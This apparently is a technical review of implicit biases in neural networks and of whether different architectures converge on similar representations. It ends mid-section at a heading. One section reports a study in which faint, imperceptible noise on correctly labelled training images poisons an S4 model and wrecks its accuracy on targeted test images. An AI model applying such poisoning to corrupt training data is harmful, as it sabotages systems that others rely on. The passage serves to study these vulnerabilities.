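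However, the table doesn't show that SGD's advantage would disappear with enough data. Its lead narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images, and from 300 to 600 it grew slightly in three of the six rows. A lead measured in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods get closer to 100%. On MNIST, random fits of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as SGD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

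It does suggest that the randomness in SGD isn't the source of the advantage, because gradient descent without random batches did better in 16 of the 18 cases. The three architectures are variants of one small convolutional network, with an extra convolutional layer in one and a wider hidden layer in another. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the balance between prior and optimiser differs between, for example, a transformer and an LSTM.

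### How long the initial weights matter

Training could also preserve or erase the effects of the initial weight distribution. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, a nine-layer network correctly classified over 99.5% of its training images at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this drop.

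With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the best and worst scales differed by only 4.3 percentage points. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated the difference and reached 94.2%. It used a higher learning rate, varied the training images, and applied weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

A network that computes abx, with two weights a and b, shows how initial weights can have a lasting effect. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, a² − b² never changes. If the target is y = x and we start at a = b = 0.1, training ends at a = b = 1. If we start at a = 3 and b = 0, it ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33. Both runs learn the same function, but in larger networks such differences in the weights can affect which function the network learns. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks a² − b² by a factor of about e^(−2ληK) after K steps with learning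 rate η. In the ResNets, test accuracy varied by 17.4 points when ληK was about 0.94 and by less than one point when it was about 4.7.

Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from weight decay and similar regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialisation. But the networks in their main experiments use batch normalisation, which, like layer normalisation, cancels the scale of the weights before it. The initial scale therefore probably had little effect on P(f). It did affect learning, because each training step changes larger weights proportionally much less.

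The experiment therefore shows that networks with nearly the same prior can generalise very differently after training, so SGD can't always be close to a Bayesian sampler. It doesn't show that training erases the architecture's biases, because the parameter-function map applies to the final weights as much as to the initial ones. Das and colleagues also studied only ResNets on one dataset, so we don't know how quickly transformers or state-space models lose the effects of their initial weights.

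### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay may add a simplicity bias of its own. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly and have a growing memory, so they can run any program. The weights must be multiples of a fixed number δ. If f has Kolmogorov complexity K(f), then for any p ≥ 1 the weights of the smallest network that computes f satisfy

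Σ |θᵢ/δ|ᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so the cheapest network has few non-zero weights, all as small as possible. The size of such a weight stores hardly any information, but its position stores about log₂ K(f) bits. A program of K(f) bits therefore needs about K(f)/log₂ K(f) weights. In the other direction, anyone can describe a network with few non-zero weights briefly by listing where they are.

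The approximation is poor at realistic sizes. For a function of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights, but the construction in the proof needs about 375,000 just to store the program. More importantly, the theorem concerns the smallest possible weights, and gradient descent may not find them. It also doesn't cover ordinary MLPs or transformers with a fixed number of layers, which can't run arbitrary programs. For those, Musat points to related results, such as Jacot's 2025 proof connecting a ResNet's weight norm with the size of a Boolean circuit.

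Musat also asked whether random weights in looped transformers favour short programs, and found evidence against it. If the weights are independent and the network keeps getting larger, either almost no network has a small norm or almost none produces output. The result is partial because it doesn't establish what networks with large norms compute. But it means that the theorem about small weights doesn't support the coding-theorem argument about random weights. Weight decay and the prior could still both favour simple functions, for different reasons.

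### Gradient descent in state-space models

State-space models provide the clearest evidence that gradient descent does more than sample from the prior. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies models with a fixed diagonal matrix A, as in some versions of S4. In this work, a large "student" model is trained on sequences labelled by a small "teacher" model of the same kind. Many parameter settings of the student fit all training sequences of a given length but fail on longer ones, so success on longer sequences depends on the student's bias.

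Let a_j be the diagonal entries of A, let b_j and c_j be the matching entries of B and C, and let the training sequence have length k. The output after the last input is

y = Σⱼ cⱼbⱼ (u_k + aⱼu_{k−1} + aⱼ²u_{k−2} + …)

and its slope with respect to a_j is

cⱼbⱼ (u_{k−1} + 2aⱼu_{k−2} + …)

Suppose all the a_j start near zero. If the next-to-last input, u_{k−1}, is also close to zero, every remaining term contains a power of a_j. All the entries then grow slowly at first, but each grows faster as it gets larger, so one becomes large enough to fit the data while the others are still near zero. The resulting model uses only a few dimensions of its state, which is a simplicity bias measured by the rank of A. If u_{k−1} is large, it changes all the entries quickly from the start, and this greedy process generally doesn't occur.

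This makes the bias easy to destroy. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, the student can learn the rule for longer sequences from a single training sequence, a 1 followed by zeros. Adding a second correctly labeled sequence, with its 1 in the next-to-last place, makes training converge to a rule that fits both sequences but fails on longer ones. In experiments, such additions raised the error from 0.0013 to 0.050 in the theorem's setting, and from 0.19 to 16.6 in a less restricted one, where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

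The researchers then trained an S4 network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus 2,500 images that kept their original labels but had noise added that was too faint for people to notice. Accuracy on 20 targeted test images fell from 80% to zero. The attack is practical, but it is weaker evidence for the mechanism because they optimised the noise against those 20 images.

Slutzky and colleagues argue that neither simplicity nor volume can explain how these models generalise. If training always found the simplest function that fits the data, and that function was already the right one, adding a correctly labelled example couldn't change the result. If training picked a random function that fits, a correct example could only help, because it rules out some wrong functions but never the target. The argument holds against strict versions of both explanations, and it shows that the path of gradient descent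 determines the outcome in this setting.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The proof guarantees the failure only for some initial weights near zero, which may be a small set. Modern state-space models usually start from values designed to preserve information for longer. The theory also assumes a fixed A, but Mamba's transitions depend on the input.

Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026), in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*, found a bias related to sequence length in linear state-space models trained to sort sequences into two classes. A one-token input gives the output CBu₁, a product of two weights and the input. With two tokens, the output also contains CABu₁, a product of three weights and the input. Doubling all the weights multiplies the first product by four and the second by eight. As the weights grow during training, the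 model therefore tends to become confident about long sequences faster. Examples that it classifies confidently have almost no influence on further training. In the simplest case, the shortest sequences end up determining the classifier, and the longer ones only need to be classified correctly.

The theorem assumes that the training loss goes to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. The leading products can also cancel, making a long sequence behave like a short one, and whether this happens can depend on the initial weights. The bias arises because the model applies the same weights a variable number of times. Katzhendler and colleagues prove the same result for linear models that have no hidden state and feed their outputs back in as inputs, so the bias isn't unique to state-space models. A transformer also reuses its weights at every position, but in a single pass a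 signal goes through a fixed number of layers. This bias is therefore best classed as component-dependent, with repeated application of the same weights as the component.

### Do architectures learn in the same order?

Two architectures could go through similar stages of learning even if they end up with different functions. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues reported that SGD learns functions of increasing complexity, and that early in training a network does little more than a linear classifier could. In 2024, Belrose and colleagues found that the predictions of Pythia language models first approach and then move away from those of models that only count words or pairs of words. The same year, Rende and colleagues found that transformers learn interactions between a few words before interactions among many.

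Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared three architectures: a Pythia transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV (a modern recurrent network), each with 130 to 169 million parameters. They trained six copies of each, and matched copies saw the same text in the same order. At 73 points during training, they measured the probabilities each model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences outside the training data.

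They compared these with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting how often a word follows the previous n − 1 words. A 1-gram probability is the word's frequency. In all three architectures, the models' predictions first correlated most strongly with word frequency, then with 2-gram probabilities, then with those for progressively longer sequences. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones got worse. Existing transformers with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and the larger models' predictions moved further from the short n-gram probabilities.

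From step 80 of the 4,000 training steps onward, the predictions of any two of the 18 new models correlated at 0.93 or higher, whether or not the models shared an architecture. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

This is good evidence that the broad order of learning on ordinary text doesn't depend on attention. It probably doesn't depend on residual connections either. All three designs have them, but Michaelov and colleagues cite a similar 2016 finding by Karpathy and colleagues in older recurrent networks. The result is much weaker evidence that the architectures acquire particular abilities in the same order. Word frequencies vary enormously, so two models that have learned little besides those frequencies will still agree closely. The test words also came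 from single sentences, so the test doesn't measure how well a model uses information from thousands of words earlier, where a fixed-size state and attention should differ most.

### How much of the order comes from the data

Different architectures could learn patterns in the same order without sharing a bias, because some patterns take more data to learn. Each training step in the experiment by Michaelov and colleagues used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so after 80 steps the models had seen about 42 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 840 tokens per entry, enough to estimate the frequencies of common words. But there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, about 60 times the number of tokens seen, and 125 trillion possible triples. No learner could have estimated the frequencies of most longer n-grams by then, so an effective learner of any architecture would start with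 word frequencies.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this idea precise. They assume that a learner picks the model p that gives the shortest total description of the model and the training labels:

cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label because the model predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per label, whereas a better rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The shortcut takes fewer total bits up to 4,500 examples, and the better rule takes fewer after that. The learner therefore moves from the simple rule to the complex one as the number of examples grows, even though its bias stays the same.

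The experiment tested the theory on images of digits that also contained a simple clue, colour, and a complex one, a set of watermarks. As the training set grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. The experiment varied the size of the training set, not the length of training, but the two increase together when a language model is trained on each text only once.

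In the theory, architecture could also matter through L(p), because a rule that is easy to express in one architecture may be hard to express in another. On ordinary text, though, L(p) may differ so much between word frequencies and longer n-grams that every architecture learns them in the same order. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases on two text collections, OpenWebText and The Pile, but both contain a lot of English with similar statistics, so the result doesn't separate the influence of the data from that of the architecture.

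A better test would use data in which simple patterns carry no information, and sparse parity comes close. When the label is the parity of four bits, no group of three or fewer bits helps to predict it, so there are no easier statistics to learn first. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues on long strings, transformers learned sparse parity but LSTMs did not.

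## Whether different networks come to represent data in the same way

Two networks that make the same predictions can still differ internally. Researchers compare their representations, the vectors of activations that each network produces for an input at a given layer. Most methods check whether inputs with similar vectors in one network also have similar vectors in the other. They don't compare the two networks' vectors entry by entry, because the vectors may have different lengths and the order of their entries is arbitrary.

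### Three ways to measure similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs. We give both networks the same n inputs, shift each network's vectors so that they average to zero, and take the inner product of every pair of vectors. This gives one n × n table for each network, K and L. Linear CKA is then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

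Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the inputs that are close together. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k inputs nearest to input i in networks A and B, then

overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

This is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. For unrelated networks it is about k/(n − 1).

The two measures can disagree almost completely. Suppose two networks each represent four pictures by a single number:

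| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 |

With one number per picture, CKA is the squared correlation, which here is (262/266)² ≈ 0.97. It is this high because the truck is far from the animals in both networks and dominates the sums. But the nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 0, because all four pictures have a different nearest neighbour in each network. The cat's, for example, is the dog in A and the fox in B.

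Nearest-neighbour overlap can also be high when CKA is low. If A places six inputs at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and B places them at 0, 1, 30, 31, 10 and 11, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both. The overlap is therefore 1, but CKA is only 0.11.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. We run an input through the early layers of the first network, pass the result through a small trained map (usually a matrix and a shift), and feed the map's output into the later layers of the second. If the combined network does the task well, the two representations are compatible up to that map. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test of functional interchangeability.

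*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews some of the results on whether different networks come to represent data in the same way. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together convolutional networks trained on different collections of photographs and found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues connected an encoder trained on English to a decoder trained on French without training a map between them, using only the similarities between inputs.

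Each method ignores certain differences:

| Method | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | all pairwise similarities | rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling a representation |
| Neighbour overlap | which inputs are closest to which | the same, and any change in distances that preserves their order |
| Stitching | whether later layers can use the information | anything the trained map can undo, such as stretching one direction |

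Stretching a representation in one direction can change both CKA and neighbour overlap, even if the next layer could easily reverse the stretch. A successful stitch shows that the second network can use the information in the first network's representation, but the first network may have used it differently. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim of convergence is neither true nor false until someone specifies which changes to a representation count as harmless. If every invertible linear change counts, any two networks can look identical when their vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs in the sample. The results of all three methods also depend on the type of input, since two networks may represent photographs similarly but not drawings.

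### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, processes them much as a language model processes tokens, and computes its answer from an extra "class token". In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare vision transformers with ResNets, mostly after training both on the same very large set of images.

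Representations in the transformers' early and late layers were quite similar, while the ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled only the lowest quarter of a transformer's, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's last third didn't closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly process the class token.

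Attention explains part of the difference between transformers and ResNets. Even in a transformer's first layer, some attention heads take information from the whole image, which a small convolution can't do. Raghu and colleagues compared subsets of the attention heads with early ResNet layers. Similarity was highest for heads that used only nearby patches, and it fell steadily as the heads used more distant ones. Transformers have to learn this local attention from data. When the researchers trained large transformers on the smaller ImageNet dataset alone, the early layers didn't learn it, and the models performed much worse.

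The similarity between early and late layers depends on skip connections (also called residual connections). Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio of the size of the signal a skip connection carries to the size of what the block adds to it, and found it was much higher in the transformer than in the ResNet. When they trained transformers without the skip connections in a single block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Removing them from a block in the middle of the network lowered performance by only 4%, so the change can't simply be due to the network failing to learn.

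This is good evidence that the uniformity depends on skip connections. But ResNets also have skip connections, and their representations aren't uniform, so having them isn't sufficient. How much of the signal the skip connections carry also matters. A ResNet shrinks its grid of image positions between stages, and a skip connection can't pass the signal on unchanged there.

Later research found that CKA can be high by chance in wide networks. This affects Raghu and colleagues' results less, because they approximated an estimator that corrects for it. It is harder to tell whether the two designs become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs in each model's representation. Models that did well on more of 19 other tasks were more similar to each other.

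The 78 models are 17 vision transformers and 61 ResNets, and they differ in size, data and training objective as well as architecture. The transformers come from well-known training programmes and include a very large one. Of the ResNets, 49 are small ResNet-18s, nearly all from a project that trained one on each of many realistic and synthetic image sets. The most capable models are therefore probably mostly transformers, so some of the similarity among them may only be similarity between transformers.

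### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues take these results as part of a general trend. Their hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and texts are the shadows, and networks trained on either recover the same reality behind them. The argument has four premises:

1. Networks with different architectures, objectives and training data often represent the same inputs in similar ways.
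2. They become more similar as they get larger and more capable.
3. This also happens between networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.
4. What they are converging on is a shared statistical model of reality.

Critics have challenged all four.

### Untrained networks can be similar too

A high CKA score between two separately trained language models on the same text does not by itself show that they have learned the same thing, because models with random weights can score higher. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using each model's vector for the last token of the prompt. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

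Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture, and that training makes models less similar. They describe the similarity that remains as "the residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics".

Unrelated models would have a neighbour overlap of only about 0.006 here, so the gap isn't just an artefact of how CKA behaves by chance. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the gap, because all 14 models are transformers. The experiment can't show whether their similarity comes from the transformer design or would appear between random networks of any kind.

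The models also receive the same prompts. A transformer with random weights tends to spread attention fairly evenly, so the last token's vector contains something close to an average over the whole prompt. Prompts that share many words then get similar vectors whatever the random weights are. In that case, the similarity between untrained models mostly reflects the overlap in wording between the prompts.

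Another of Usama and Chang's results fits this explanation. CKA between models was 0.000 at the embedding layer, where no token has yet received information from any other. They attribute this to the models' different vocabularies, but even unrelated vectors normally score somewhat above zero. We would expect a score of exactly zero if all the prompts ended in the same token, because centring would then turn every vector into zero. The similarity between untrained models would then have to come entirely from how they combine the earlier tokens. Usama and Chang also take the rise in CKA after the embedding layer as evidence that learned transformations create the similarity, but this is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.864 for models that have learned nothing.

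Similarity also depends on which layers are compared. The reported CKA is 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models and 0.917 for deep layers, both above the average for untrained models.

The fall from 0.864 to 0.612 doesn't show that the remaining similarity is left over from before training, because training could have replaced a similarity based on shared words with a weaker one based on meaning. Comparing each trained model with the untrained version of another would help to decide this, since those scores should also be high if the similarity is left over. The experiment does show that we can infer little about learning from a high raw score between two language models unless we know how untrained models score on the same prompts.

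### Whether more capable networks are more alike

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis compares language models with vision models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision transformer and their captions to a language model. They measured neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Random averaging is a less likely explanation for this match, because one network receives pixels and the other words.

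"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA, found only a very weak trend, and switched to neighbour overlap. It argues that CKA is too strict because it also counts how two networks compare unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but the switch followed a disappointing result, and the later dispute is largely about whether the choice of measure matters.

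*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is through width. If two networks produce independent random vectors of length d for n inputs, their CKA is above zero and grows with d/n, which went up to 8 in this experiment. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. The second is through depth. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

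To correct for both, they randomly shuffled which caption belonged to which image, recomputed the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. If c is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max(0, (s − c)/(1 − c))

Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models placed the same inputs close together, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the "Aristotelian" representation hypothesis.

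Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself can remove the trend. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary substantially. The pair of layers with the highest chance level therefore determines the threshold c, and that pair may not have the highest score.

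Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model has 0.55 and 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the small model now scores higher. But if the larger model's high threshold comes from a layer other than its best one, we can't infer from this reversal whether its best layer has become less similar.

The table shows how CKA with vision models changed with language-model size in four families. A trend of 1 means CKA always rose with size, and −1 means it always fell.

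| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend stayed in the same direction after calibration in all four families. The trend also barely changed when they took the maximum but used a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. Whether representations converge globally therefore remains an open question.

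Their evidence doesn't establish this, though. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, and three models would fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend in LLaMA-1, a result the researchers had not predicted.

The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values first, because a few very large activations can dominate the distances. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Cutting off extreme values is sensible, but even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on it.

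### Structure and distance

CKA uses numerical similarities across the whole dataset, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only which inputs are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences by using a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the example with four pictures, network A links cat–dog, dog–fox and fox–truck, and network B links cat–fox, fox–dog and dog–truck, so they share one link out of three, dog–fox.

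On the same 204 pairs of models, the overlap between spanning trees also increased with capability after calibration. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if the two networks disagreed about its length. When the tolerance was set so that a 10% difference in length reduced the weight to about 0.39, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. With a tolerance ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%, and the trend with capability became flatter. They conclude that networks converge in structure at both local and global scales, but much less in distances.

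The conclusion about distances is well supported and agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found. The conclusion about global structure is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the networks shared. The two measures therefore overlap heavily. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but there was no clear evidence that they increased with model size.

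### How similar images and text become

The highest neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues found between a language model and a vision model was 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, so the networks clearly share something. But even for the best pair of layers, they agree on average on fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the differences unexplained.

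The overlap also depends on the size of the dataset. *Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke and colleagues, found that it falls sharply on larger datasets when k stays at 10. Shi and colleagues discuss this result, and in their own test the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. With more images, the ten nearest are closer and harder to tell apart, so the test becomes stricter.

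The chance level fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about 2.3 times chance in the small dataset to 14 times chance in the large one, even though it became tiny in absolute terms. Between Pythia models trained from different random seeds, the overlap hardly changed with dataset size. Vision and language models seem to represent broad groupings of inputs similarly, but fine distinctions much less so, while two copies of one architecture trained on the same text represent both similarly.

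Some of the difference may arise because a short caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions increased the alignment.

### A shared model of reality

The most ambitious premise is that networks converge on a statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues support it with a mathematical argument about contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell things that occur together from things that don't. In an idealised case, the best representation f satisfies

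f(a) · f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If a and b each occur in 5% of scenes and occur together in 1%, the ratio is 0.01/0.0025 = 4, so they appear together four times as often as independent things would. If images and sentences both describe the same events without losing any information, these ratios are the same for both, and so are the inner products.

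As an illustration, the researchers recovered similar arrangements of colours from pixels that occur near each other in photographs and from language models trained on text. Both arrangements resembled how people perceive colours. The researchers acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only if no information is lost, and captions always lose some.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further objections. The probabilities may differ between training sets. A network's vectors have at most a few thousand entries, which may be too few to reproduce the ratios for billions of things. The argument also covers only certain contrastive learners, while most language models learn by predicting the next token.

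Even in the ideal case, the representation a network learns depends on its training objective. Shi and colleagues proved that two common contrastive objectives, trained on unlimited data from the same simple world, produce representations that agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. That relationship would explain why nearest-neighbour measures show more agreement than CKA does, but it accounted for almost none of the mismatch between the real vision and language models they tested, so real networks must also disagree about the order.

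Bangachev and colleagues propose a different account of what networks share. Each input has a few attributes out of a large set, and a network represents it as a weighted sum of the directions for those attributes:

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z lists the attributes of the input X and is the same for every network, but the weights M and the directions A depend on the network. Inputs that share many attributes are close together in any good network, but the distance between them depends on the weights. An input can therefore have the same nearest neighbours in two networks, but at different distances.

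They tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. For most pairs of models, and especially for pairs of a vision and a language model, neighbour overlap was higher between the features than between the original activations. Subtracting each model's average vector also increased the overlap, for every pair. Some of the gain from sparse features may have a similar cause, because the researchers dropped features active on more than 10% of inputs, which removes much of what most inputs have in common. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, as we'd expect if rare words have noisier representations. These results make the account plausible, but they concern similarity between whole sets of features, and matching individual features across architectures is a separate problem.

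*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity between networks can't establish what either represents. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs, but also for horses in poor light. We could say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Both interpretations would also fit a second network with exactly the same pattern of activity, so the match between the networks can't show which is correct. Landau and Keren suggest studying how later parts of a network use a state, since its function may determine what it represents.

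This objection is strong against the claim that networks recover the structure of reality itself, but much weaker against the more modest claim that they learn similar statistics, which is enough for most purposes. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues in support, but the chance correlations in that work are between two networks, not between a network and the things it might represent.

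### The three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Second, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to fit data in simple ways. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to get stronger with size, so larger models should end up with the same simple solution.

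They don't test the three explanations separately, and larger models usually also train on more data, so the trend with scale fits all three. Usama and Chang's results count somewhat against the idea that solving more tasks makes models more alike, because their models were generally more similar on problems that most of them failed. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones.

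One weakness of the argument from simplicity bias is that evidence from random networks gives only limited support to the idea that the bias grows with network size. Width made no difference, and extra depth strengthened the bias in some designs but weakened it in others.

The other weakness is that a simple function doesn't determine a representation. Suppose a network's output is Wh(x), where h(x) is its last representation. For any invertible matrix V,

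(WV⁻¹)(Vh(x)) = Wh(x)

so a second network can replace h(x) with Vh(x) and compute exactly the same function. Its inputs may nevertheless have different neighbours and different distances. A prior over functions such as P(f) can't distinguish between the two networks.

Shi and colleagues showed that this matters in linear autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met their standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. More data didn't help, because the starting weights determined which V each run ended up with. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. A preference for small weights can therefore produce shared representations in cases where simplicity of the function isn't enough. The problem may be smaller in practice, since all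 96 pairs of larger image networks trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

### How much of this evidence varies the architecture

Huh and colleagues state their hypothesis for networks of different architectures, but most of the evidence compares transformers with transformers.

| Evidence | Networks | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | ResNets and vision transformers | convolution or attention; both have residual connections |
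| Huh and colleagues, vision models | 61 ResNets and 17 vision transformers | architecture, along with size, data and objective |
| Huh and colleagues, images and text | vision and language transformers | kind of data, size |
| Gröger and colleagues; You and colleagues | the same kinds of transformers, plus video models | kind of data, size |
| Shi and colleagues, pretrained models | vision and language transformers | kind of data, size, random seed |
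| Usama and Chang | language transformers | details within the transformer design |
| Bangachev and colleagues | 30 representations from text, image and combined models | many properties, but their analysis has no variable for architecture |

The debate about calibration concerns only transformers. Its outcome will affect whether we can conclude that vision and language models converge, but it can't show whether attention is necessary for convergence. The studies that vary the architecture compare convolutional networks with attention-based ones, though all of these networks have residual connections. Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching experiments predate ResNets, so at least one kind of similarity doesn't require residual connections, but those experiments only joined convolutional networks to each other.

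None of these comparisons includes an LSTM, a plain MLP or a state-space model. Michaelov and colleagues found that a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV make very similar predictions, but networks can compute the same outputs from different representations, as the linear autoencoders show. The models Michaelov and colleagues studied would suit a direct test of neighbour overlap, because researchers could compare the overlap between architectures with the overlap between two copies of the same architecture.

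## Whether the same features appear in transformers, state-space models and convolutional networks

Researchers try to match individual features between networks because a high CKA score doesn't show which properties of the input both networks encode. Features are the properties that a network represents as directions in its activation space. Researchers have directly compared the features of transformers with those of Mamba and recurrent networks.

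The idea that different networks learn the same features is part of the universality hypothesis, which comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues about convolutional networks that classify images. The essay claims that networks represent meaningful features as directions, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". For example, convolutional networks tend to detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. They also contain detectors for a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, which help separate an object from its background.

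The same group later reported that every vision model they had explored in detail contained neurons that detect curves. One of these models, InceptionV1, has neither attention nor residual connections, so simple visual features like these don't depend on either. But these are case studies of features that people could recognise, so they don't measure what share of a network's features also appears in other networks.

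### Why single neurons are hard to compare

Matching neurons (the individual entries of an activation vector) is a poor way to measure what share of their features two networks have in common, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, and each neuron then contributes to many features.

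Suppose one network has a neuron that represents a single feature, while in another network, each neuron carrying that feature sums k independent features of equal strength. The correlation between the first neuron and any of these summing neurons is then only 1/√k. With 100 features per neuron, it is 0.1, even though both networks encode the feature perfectly.

Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that only 1% to 5% of neurons recurred across GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Mamba has no close counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's MLP, and when Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's MLP neurons with the nearest equivalent in Mamba, they found almost no similarity.

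### Matching features instead

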